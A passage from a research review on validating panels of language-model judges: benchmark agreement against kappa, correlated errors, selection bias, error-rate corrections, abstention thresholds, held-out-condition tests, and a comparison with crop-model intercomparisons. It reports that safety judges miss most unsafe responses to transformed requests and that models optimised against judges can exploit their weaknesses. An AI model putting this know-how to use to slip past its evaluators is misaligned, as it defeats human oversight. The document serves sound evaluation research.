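Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on three established benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments, but their audit had no familiar set for comparison. MT-Bench contains 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, labeled by which answer people preferred or whether they called it a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items labeled for objective correctness, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table gives raw agreement with the labels, followed by kappa, for five of the judges.

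| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.51 | 96.4%, 0.84 | 95.6%, 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.49 | 95.6%, 0.88 | 94.3%, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.47 | 66.4%, 0.28 | 89.2%, 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2%, 0.45 | 66.7%, 0.31 | 88.3%, 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8%, 0.43 | 86.8%, 0.72 | 92.0%, 0.83 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, but that explains only part of the gap on MT-Bench. If three verdicts were equally common, two raters would agree a third of the time by chance, and raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. The best judge's kappa was 0.51. The raw figure excludes items that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them,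 so much of the gap probably reflects the judges' trouble with ties.

Two safety judges in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) showed a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. They agreed on 90% of 400 responses, but their kappa was only about 0.59 because unsafe verdicts were rare. Llama Guard flagged 62 responses as unsafe, and the other judge called 26 of those safe.

A judge's rank on MT-Bench was a poor predictor of its rank on JudgeBench or RewardBench. Rank correlations computed from the published rankings were 0.50 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, 0.51 between MT-Bench and RewardBench, and 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

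Small differences between judges explain some of the changes in rank. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny change could move a judge several places, and JudgeBench has few items, which makes its scores noisier. But chance can't explain the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on JudgeBench. Their raw agreement differed by less than a point on MT-Bench but by 30 points on JudgeBench, so they must have given different verdicts on more than a quarter of JudgeBench's items. A developer who validated both on MT-Bench would have had little reason to prefer either one.

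Moving from MT-Bench to JudgeBench changes the criterion as well as the inputs, from which answer people prefer to which answer is correct. Developers often make the same change when they validate a judge on general chat and then use it to check mathematics or code. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, which may have reduced some judges' performance most on the harder items.

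### Agreement with itself and agreement with others

Norman and colleagues found that developers who run a judge several times and trust the verdicts it repeats can be misled. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs there and 37% on JudgeBench. The median judge's reversal rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, although the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%.

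*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well the frequency of a model's answer predicts whether it is correct. The models answered exam questions instead of judging answers, so the evidence applies to judges only indirectly. Fifty-three participants from a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. The questions were multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond and mathematics problems from the AIME competition. Ding calculated the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one and checked whether that answer was correct.

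The rank correlation between these two measures was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was lowest for GPT-4.1 on the science questions. In 77% of its results there, at least 80% of the answers matched, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave matching answers less often and was slightly more accurate.

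These correlations describe how often one model agrees with itself, so they don't directly measure agreement within a panel, whose members might make different mistakes. Ding tested agreement between models in a much smaller, exploratory comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions.

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
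| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

Two models that both get a four-option question wrong can pick different wrong answers, so picking the same one is a sign that they share misconceptions or habits. The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain option letters. The result for Opus could still be due to chance, and a few questions may have faulty answer keys.

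GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions. These rates and the counts of matching errors imply that about 20% to 45% of their shared answers were wrong. Agreement between the companies' models was therefore useful evidence that an answer was correct, but far from proof.

Four language-model judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, ranked the tested models almost identically, with a concordance coefficient of 0.984 out of 1. *Magis-Bench* attributes this agreement to differences in the models' quality, but shared preferences in legal writing could produce the same ranking.

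### Changes in the evaluated model or task

Judges can also become outdated as the models they evaluate improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) trained judges on responses from one generation of models and tested them on responses from others. Most did poorly on responses from newer models, which developers mostly need to evaluate, but had few problems with responses from older ones. All the judges were somewhat less accurate on questions that were not in their training data.

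How well a judge agrees with people can depend heavily on which model it is evaluating. *MultiBreak* (2026), a safety benchmark, compared a GPT-4.1-mini judge with people on responses from five models. Kappa was 0.74, 0.54 and 0.15 for three of the models and approximately zero for the other two, meaning agreement was about what chance would produce. An average over all five would have hidden the judge's failure on those two.

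Disagreement between judges is sometimes a warning sign. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, three judges scored factual correctness more consistently for question answering than for summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.68 for question answering and 0.55 for summaries. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used a panel of three judges that was unanimous on only 22% of about 276,000 items. An outside judge mostly agreed with the panel's majority on HarmBench but agreed less often on open-ended cybersecurity tasks, and its disagreements were concentrated on items where the panel was split. Neither comparison used human labels, so they show only that the judges agreed less on some material.

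Agreement can also rise when judges have less information. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had judges assess whether AI agents had used software tools correctly, with and without reference answers. Two judges agreed on 79% of verdicts on average when they had the reference answers and on 93% when they didn't. Kappa also rose, from 0.42 to 0.56. The paper attributes the increase to the judges using a narrower range of verdicts rather than to genuine consensus. A developer who picked the setup with higher agreement would therefore have judges work without reference answers.

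### One panel under two conditions

No published study seems to have run the same panel of judges on both familiar and shifted outputs, with human labels for both, and reported how often the judges agreed and how often they were right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, although it changed the question put to the judges instead of the outputs. Five language-model judges and three people scored the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. They rated task quality, which depends on requirements a reader can verify, as well as linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, which the paper treats as subjective. The table gives average correlations.

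| Question | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On the subjective questions, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Their agreement with one another was somewhat informative, because it was also lower on the questions where they matched people less well. But it fell by only about a third, while their correlation with people fell by 43% to 50%, so an observer who saw only the judges' scores would have underestimated the problem.

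A single person's ratings contain a lot of noise, and averaging several people's ratings removes some of it. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of three people on task quality, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52. That is higher than the correlation between two people, but only because the average was easier to match. Combining the judges did not bring them closer to people either, because the combined scores moved towards the judges' shared ratings rather than the human ones.

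*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on responses to a set of Chinese-language requests and to transformed versions of those requests. On the responses to the transformed requests, Llama Guard 4 was 82% accurate but caught only 43% of the unsafe ones. These figures imply that about 20% of the responses were unsafe, so a judge that called everything safe would have been about 80% accurate.

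The judges did badly on the two kinds of transformation that produced the most unsafe responses. On one of them, the seven judges caught between 0.7% and 14% of the unsafe responses. Any two judges must therefore have agreed on the wrong verdict for at least 72% of these responses. For several categories of harm, though, the judges' verdicts conflicted with the reference labels less often after the transformation. The paper warns against interpreting this as greater robustness. The reference labels are less reliable than purely human ones because a model helped produce them, experts checked only samples, and the accuracy figures leave out disputed cases.

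### Judges built on recent models

Newer judges can agree closely with people when the criteria are clear. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked an AI agent's work against detailed criteria and agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, a kappa of about 0.90. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded factual answers from four frontier models, and its kappa with human graders ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 across the four. Changing the evaluated model had little effect there, unlike in *MultiBreak*. Easier grading may be part of the reason, so these results don't show that newer judges would also pass an adversarial safety audit. No such audit of the latest frontier models as judges seems to exist.

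Very large comparisons of recent judges often measure only agreement. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 classify about 573,000 outputs by whether they contained explicit reasoning. The judges agreed on 97% of outputs overall, and on 94% to nearly 100% for each of the six models evaluated. This is good evidence that judges can continue to agree when the model being evaluated changes.

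Three other studies compared recent judges with one another and with people on tasks that require more interpretation. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classify why students answered mathematics questions wrongly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models to assess responses to users showing signs of psychosis. *ScopeBench* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to assess responses about cultural norms, and compared GPT-5.5's assessments with people's. The table gives the kappas.

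| Task | Between judges | Judge and people | Majority vote and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' mistakes | 0.76–0.78 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.57 |
| Responses to users with psychosis | 0.51–0.70 | 0.56–0.75 | 0.74 |
| Cultural norms | 0.68 | 0.72 | – |

The students' mistakes were the only case in which the judges clearly agreed more with one another than with people. In both studies that used a majority vote, the best single judge did at least as well as the vote. Averages over a whole task can also hide criteria on which judges agree poorly with people. In the psychosis study, the majority's kappa with people ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion.

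In the study by Cohn and colleagues, all three judges tended to give a diagnosis when people thought there was too little information. People decided that 21 of 100 excerpts didn't contain enough information for a diagnosis, but each judge reached that conclusion for only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, a student had given two correct steps of a division before the recording cut off, and all three judges diagnosed a conceptual gap. Using a newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning did not improve agreement with people (kappa = 0.59).

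This study is also limited because the researchers deliberately chose many difficult excerpts and the judges classified students' answers instead of an AI system's outputs. The two human raters initially agreed with a kappa of only 0.59 and settled 29 disputed cases by discussion. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous conversations, but diagnoses based on unfinished answers are harder to defend.

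*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, rechecked its judge when it added newer systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers compared the judge's labels with their own on 105 responses covering every condition, 45 chosen partly because they were hard to score, and 21 more from another new model. On two measures, nearly all responses received the same label, so kappa was low even though raw agreement was high. The researchers therefore also examined individual disagreements before deciding to keep the judge.

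## How far a small calibrated subset of a panel can be trusted

Nine judges cost about three times as much to run as three, so developers have a good reason to keep only a few, usually those that agree best with people on a labelled set. This is safe if the dropped judges added little information and if those kept stay accurate when the inputs change, which is the less reliable of the two assumptions.

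### How little the extra judges add

Kohli's panel of nine judges came from seven model families. They did the same sentence-pair task as the BERT copies, on 1,000 items from the MNLI collection. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. By the Kish formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The table shows the same calculation for every possible smaller panel.

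| Judges in the subset | Average effective number | Highest for any subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.17 |
| 7 | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

On average, a subset of five judges keeps 90% of the full panel's effective number, and a subset of three keeps 78%. The effective number was similar on 1,000 items from each of three other datasets, ranging from 1.99 to 2.48. Rewording the prompt barely changed it, but asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

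Newer judges have not raised the effective number. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on three of the same datasets and found an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23.

They also compared how the judges' votes split with how 100 people's labels split, which matters for items on which people reasonably disagree. The 32 judges matched the human split about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. On a separate set of online comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges matched the human split about as closely as 1.5 people would.

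Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two same-company pairs had correlations of about 0.44. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven had an effective number of 1.93, below the average for seven judges. The most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

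Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found shared errors on a much larger scale. According to Kohli, the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. If this counts only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, independent guessing on four-option questions would produce agreement about 33% of the time.

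A smaller panel is less likely to include a dissenter, a loss that the effective number doesn't reflect. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The published vote counts imply that three of the nine judges, picked at random, would be unanimous on about 57% of items and right on about 81% of those, so their unanimity would be more common but less reliable than the full panel's.

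### Why an earlier panel did better

The best single judge in Kohli's study was about as accurate as the panel's majority vote on MNLI (71.8% against 72.0%) and more accurate on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs (84.2% against 77.7%). This seems to contradict Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), who found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that three small judges did better than GPT-4 at less than a seventh of the cost.

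Their judges mostly checked whether an answer to a factual question contained a reference answer. The table gives each judge's kappa with human labels on three sets of questions. The last column is the Kendall correlation between each judge's ranking of chatbots and the ranking from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot ranking |
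|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. That doesn't fit these results, which report every member separately. The panel beat its best member on the chatbot ranking and on two of the three question sets, though the gains on those two sets were only 0.014 and 0.004.

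The larger advantage over GPT-4 came partly from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

Both results can hold because the value of a vote depends on how good the judges are relative to each other. The three small judges were about equally good on Natural Questions, so a vote could correct some of the mistakes they didn't share without overruling a much better judge. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than the majority, but weaker judges that shared errors outvoted it.

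Finding the best judge also requires labels, and the best judge can differ between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the nine-judge panel by 6.5 points on SNLI. On MNLI, which poses the same task with different sentences, it was right 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points below the panel. So even if a panel rarely beats the best judge, it gives some protection against choosing one that does worse on new data.

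### Selection error

When a developer picks the judge with the highest score, that score also tends to overstate the judge's accuracy. Suppose nine judges are each right on 70% of all items, and a developer tests them on the same 100. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 points. If the judges' errors are independent, the highest of the nine scores will on average be about 1.49 standard deviations above 70%. The winner will therefore appear to be about 77% accurate, even though it is no better than the others.

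Correlated errors reduce this effect. An easy batch of items raises all nine scores together, which doesn't help to separate the judges, so only the rest of the variation affects the choice. For judges of equal accuracy $a$ tested on $n$ items, with error correlation $\phi$, the average overstatement is roughly

$$c_k \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\phi}$$

where $c_k$ depends on the number of judges and is 1.49 for nine. With a correlation of 0.39, the winner looks about 5.3 points too good on 100 items and 1.7 points too good on 1,000.

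Choosing several judges by their scores also favors those that scored well by luck. If their errors are independent, the three highest scorers out of nine would look about 4.6 points too good on average. The developer may then search for the combination with the best majority vote, which adds more chances for a panel to score well by luck. Nine judges form 84 possible panels of three, and 32 judges form 201,376 possible panels of five.

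Li and colleagues evaluated all 201,376 five-judge panels, and every seven-judge panel, on each of four datasets. On every dataset, some panels had both a more accurate majority vote and more varied errors than the panel of the most accurate judges. On SNLI, replacing at most two of the five most accurate judges raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 86.9% to 88.4%. In the swaps that most increased the variety of errors, the judges removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

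This is good evidence that the most accurate judges can be redundant. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the chosen panels on the same items they had used to choose them. For panels of five, they picked the best of 3,645 candidates. If two panels differ in whether they are right on 6% of 1,000 items, the difference in their accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points from chance alone. The swaps chosen for variety raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, so some of those gains may well disappear on new items.

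The measure of variety can also be unstable. When Li and colleagues divided each dataset in half and ranked panels by variety in each half, the two rankings had correlations above 0.91 on MNLI but only 0.37 to 0.55 on AlphaNLI, where judges pick the more plausible of two explanations. On AlphaNLI, which subset looked best therefore depended heavily on which familiar items the researchers used.

Choosing the subset on one set of labels and scoring it on another removes the upward bias but leaves the noise. For a judge with 70% accuracy, 100 fresh labels give a margin of about plus or minus 9 points at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 900 labels. Fresh labels from the familiar distribution also cannot be used to tell whether the subset will fail under distribution shift.

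### Correcting for the evaluator's errors

A developer who only needs the overall share of correct answers can use an imperfect judge by estimating its error rates. The same approach works for a subset of a panel if the developer treats the subset's majority vote as a single judge and measures its error rates directly. Calculating them from each member's error rates would require assuming that the members err independently.

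Lee and colleagues recommend correcting a judge's pass rate by subtracting one minus its specificity, then dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and half the answers are correct, it passes 45% + 10% = 55% of answers. The formula gives (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 50%, the true share of correct answers.

Now suppose the new answers contain subtler mistakes, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.6. Half the answers are still correct, but the judge passes 65% of all the answers. A developer who still uses the old specificity will calculate that (0.65 − 0.2)/0.7 = 64% are correct, so the correction removes only about one of the 15 points of error.

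Other corrections fail in different ways. The difference method, used in prediction-powered inference, measures how far the judge's pass rate is above or below the human pass rate on labelled data, then subtracts that difference from the new pass rate. The conditional method measures what fraction of passed answers and what fraction of failed answers are correct, then applies those two rates to the new verdicts. The table compares all three corrections for the judge in the example, calibrated on a set where half the answers are correct.

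| New inputs | True share correct | Judge's pass rate | Lee and colleagues | Difference method | Conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the labelled set | 50% | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fewer correct answers | 20% | 34% | 20% | 29% | 35% |
| Specificity falls to 0.6 | 50% | 65% | 64% | 60% | 57% |

The method of Lee and colleagues handles a change in the share of correct answers, but it performs worst of the three here when the judge's specificity changes. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.7 here, and this magnifies any error in the assumed rates. With a weaker judge, for which the divisor is only 0.3, the same change in specificity would distort the estimate by 33 points.

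The method therefore suits a developer who scores several systems of different quality on the same kind of task, if the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers don't vary between systems. It doesn't suit a move from ordinary to adversarial outputs, on which *A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges little better than chance. Lee and colleagues also discuss letting the error rates depend on a known feature such as response length. This helps when the mix of lengths changes, but only if the judge's error rates for responses of a given length stay the same.

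A developer who has labels from the new inputs may not need the judge to estimate the overall share of correct answers, because labelling a random sample gives an unbiased estimate by itself. Lee and colleagues calculated when it is more precise to use the same number of labels to measure a judge's error rates and then run the judge on a very large test set. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. The judge in the example falls just short. All seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena also fell short, including Claude Opus 4.6, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

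A corrected pass rate also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so a developer who uses a subset to block individual responses needs a different kind of calibration.

### Calibrating on some models and testing on others

One option is to let judges abstain. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used three judges in sequence to compare pairs of responses. Mistral-7B judges each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no verdict.

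Each judge's confidence was measured by prompting it several times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the probabilities it gave to each answer. This was more reliable than using the probability from a single prompt. For GPT-4 on one benchmark, it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

The procedure uses human-labelled items to set each judge's threshold. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps, each time calculating an upper confidence limit on how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above the threshold. It stops before that limit exceeds the permitted rate. For example, if 300 labelled items clear a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 36 of them (12%), the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 14.8%, so a developer who allows 15% disagreement can accept the threshold.

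The safety margin guards against selection error. Jung and colleagues also tried choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled items, without a margin. With GPT-4 and a target of 85% agreement, this met the target on new items in only 54% of 1,000 random splits of Chatbot Arena data. The full procedure, which is designed to fail in at most 10% of splits, met it in 91%.

That guarantee requires the labelled and new items to come from the same distribution. To see how the judges performed under a shift, Jung and colleagues divided the evaluated models into two groups, calibrated the judges on one group's responses and tested them on the other's. The table shows averages over 1,000 splits.

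| Target agreement with people | Agreement reached | Share of items given a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The method still met its target success rate under the shift, but the judges gave verdicts on fewer items. At the 85% target, they gave verdicts on 55.4% of items, compared with 63.2% without the shift. The steady success rate is encouraging for developers who want to use old judges on new models.

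However, the shift was mild. Both groups came from Chatbot Arena, so the kinds of prompts and the source of the human preferences stayed the same. The researchers split the models at random, so the test models were not systematically newer or better than the calibration models. Nobody had optimised the responses against the judges. The 1,000 splits reused one collection of about 5,200 items, so they repeatedly test one kind of shift.

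The target is also an average over all the items that receive a verdict. Judges that agree with people 89% of the time on nine-tenths of those items and 50% of the time on the rest still reach 85%. Abstention helps with the weak tenth only if the judges are less confident on it. The judges tended to abstain where people disagreed with one another. Low confidence is a useful warning when people and judges are both uncertain, but a judge that confidently misreads a new kind of response will not abstain.

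### Better ways to combine the votes

When a subset's errors overlap, a developer could try to recover the lost accuracy by weighting its votes. Kohli tried three methods on the full nine-judge panel. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes, without labels, but assumes that judges err independently for any given correct answer. The second weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items, and the third chooses weights that offset the measured correlations between their errors. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

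| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Correlation weights | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Accounting for correlations helped on three datasets but lowered the score on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points, even though the researchers estimated the weights from labelled items in the same dataset. Distribution shift could make such weights worse, because the developer would also have to assume that the correlations stay the same.

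CARE, a method by Jitian Zhao and colleagues (2026), models the dependence explicitly. Li and colleagues describe it as separating the quality of an answer from other hidden causes that make judges agree. Kohli reports that it reduces aggregation error by up to 25%, so an error of 8% would fall to 6% at best. Kohli expects CARE to have the same limit as the other methods but did not test it on the nine judges. It should help most when a bias affects some judges more than others, because votes alone cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share equally.

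A judge can also fail completely. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) studied panels that score a response on several attributes at once in *ROPOLL*. When a judge's reply doesn't follow the required format, the program that reads it records zeros. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed 33% of the time.

They replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. Suppose two judges rate a response (4, 4) and (4, 3) for helpfulness and accuracy, and a third judge's unreadable reply counts as (0, 0). The mean is about (2.7, 2.3), but the geometric median is (4, 3), so the unreadable reply has much less influence.

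Acharya and colleagues tested this with 13 open models on three benchmarks, after corrupting up to half the scores. When corrupted scores took extreme values at random on each attribute, the geometric median had about 19% less error than the mean. When corrupted scores could lie far outside the scale, its error was orders of magnitude lower, though a developer could prevent much of this problem by rejecting impossible scores. The mean did better when judges were only imprecise.

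The theory behind the method assumes that fewer than half the judges are corrupted and that the others are right on average, so with three judges it can protect against one failure. Suppose the correct score for an unfamiliar kind of response is (4, 4), but two of the three judges give (0, 0) and only the third scores it correctly. The geometric median is then (0, 0), which is further from the correct score than the mean of about (1.3, 1.3).

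### Leaving out one condition at a time

Before relying on a subset, a developer can test it under distribution shift. The developer holds out one kind of input while choosing and calibrating the subset, then tests the subset on that input. For AI evaluators, the held-out inputs could be those from one topic, language, evaluated model or method of attack. For three-model crop ensembles, they might be those from a new site or climate.

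The test takes five steps:

1. Collect human labels under several conditions that differ in the ways the developer expects future inputs to differ.
2. Hide one condition completely. Use the others to choose the subset, its voting rule, its thresholds and its estimated error rates.
3. Freeze all of these and run the subset on the hidden condition. Record how often its members agree, how often they are wrong when they agree, and how far any corrected estimate is from the human result.
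4. Repeat this for every condition, choosing the subset afresh each time. Run the full panel and the best single judge on the same hidden items for comparison.
5. Examine each condition separately, and note whether the chosen members keep changing.

Step 2 has to include the choice of judges. If a developer picks three judges using all the data and hides conditions only when setting thresholds, the hidden labels have already influenced the result through the choice of judges, which is the selection error the test is supposed to avoid.

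The table shows how the results might look for a hypothetical panel of three with 200 labels per condition.

| Hidden condition | Unanimous verdicts | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic | 78% | 8% | 86% |
| Newer model | 80% | 10% | 84% |
| Longer answers | 76% | 9% | 85% |
| Another language | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| Adversarial prompts | 82% | 35% | 63% |

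The subset is clearly unfit for adversarial prompts, where its members agree most often, even though its average accuracy of 79% might seem acceptable. A developer who tracked only agreement would have worried about the other language instead.

The lowest result tends to understate the subset's accuracy, because selection error also works in reverse. If the subset were 80% accurate under all five conditions, the lowest of the five scores would still average about 3 points below that. Chance cannot plausibly explain a result of 63%, but it could explain much of a small gap. When the score under the worst condition is close to the acceptable limit, the developer should label more items from that condition before deciding.

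The number of conditions limits the test more than the number of items does. If a future condition resembles the five tested ones as much as they resemble one another, there is about a one-in-six chance that the subset will do worse on it than on any of the five. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would require testing 19 conditions. Labelling thousands more items from the same five would make each result more precise but wouldn't change the chance.

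Jung and colleagues' experiment resembles a simple form of this procedure, with groups of evaluated models as the conditions. A developer could make the test harder by calibrating on older models and testing on newer ones, or by holding out a whole topic as well as a group of models. Holding out both matters because a subset may work well when either the topic or the model is new but fail when both are.

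Optimisation needs a separate test because the subset's scores shape the outputs. The developer has to choose the subset first, optimise a model against it for a limited time and then have people label the results. The labelled results should include responses that every evaluator in the subset scores highly, since optimisation favours those. If the developer changes the subset after seeing the labels, the new subset needs its own optimisation run, because the model may exploit different weaknesses in the evaluators.

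## Comparisons of crop and grassland models

Tests of one panel of AI evaluators on both familiar and unfamiliar material are rare, but crop scientists have run similar tests on their models for more than a decade. In an intercomparison, many research groups simulate the same fields under one protocol, and the organisers compare the results with measurements. Crop models predict harvests instead of scoring another system's outputs, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of a reward model or a judge. But crop modellers, like people who build panels of AI evaluators, calibrate on limited data, combine results by mean or median, and then use the ensemble where there are no measurements.

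### What a crop model calculates

A process-based crop model is a set of equations for the mechanisms that make a crop grow. These include development, leaf growth, light capture, and the uptake of water and nitrogen (Stöckle and Kemanian, 2020, *Can Crop Models Identify Critical Gaps in Genetics, Environment, and Management Interactions?*). A typical model works through the season one day at a time. It adds up daily warmth to estimate how far the crop has developed, then calculates how much sunlight the leaves intercept and how much biomass that light produces. Many models then estimate grain yield by multiplying the final above-ground biomass by the harvest index, the share of that biomass that is grain.

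Suppose a wheat crop intercepts 800 megajoules of sunlight per square metre over the season and produces 1.5 grams of biomass per megajoule. That is 1,200 grams per square metre, or 12 tonnes per hectare. With a harvest index of 45%, the yield is 5.4 tonnes per hectare.

Calibrating a crop model means estimating its parameters by fitting it to experimental data. Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2021) note in *The chaos in calibrating crop models* that calibration has an important effect on the results. Albanito, McBey and colleagues (2022) report in *How Modelers Model* that models that also simulate soil chemistry often have 100 to 1,000 parameters. Field data rarely contain enough information to determine them all.

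This is another example of underspecification. Suppose that in a second model the wheat intercepts only 600 megajoules of light but has a harvest index of 60%. This model also predicts 5.4 tonnes, so we cannot tell from the measured yield which model is right. If drought cuts the intercepted light to 500 megajoules in both models, the first predicts 3.4 tonnes and the second 4.5.

In a blind intercomparison, the organisers give every group the same weather, soil and management data, but withhold the field measurements until the groups have submitted their simulations. In a calibrated run, the groups see some or all of the measurements first and adjust their models to match.

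### Five stages from blind to calibrated

*Assessing uncertainties in crop and pasture ensemble model simulations of productivity* (Ehrhardt, Soussana and colleagues, 2017) compared 24 models at nine sites on four continents. Sixteen models simulated crop rotations in Canada, France, India, Australia and Brazil, and 12 simulated grazed grassland in the United States, New Zealand, France and Britain. Four models did both. The models were somewhat less varied than their number suggests, because five were versions of APSIM and four were versions of DayCent.

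The teams predicted yields and emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that soils release. They knew the sites only by codes such as C1 and G4. The organisers released data in five stages, and no team saw the next batch until every team had submitted its results for the current one:

1. Weather, initial soil properties and basic management during the experiment.
2. Historical weather and management, with regional statistics for wheat yield and pasture productivity.
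3. Dates of plant development, leaf area, observed grain yields, and monthly estimates of the grass that animals ate or farmers cut.
4. Soil temperature, moisture and mineral nitrogen during the experiment.
5. The remaining measurements, including grassland growth and nitrous oxide emissions.

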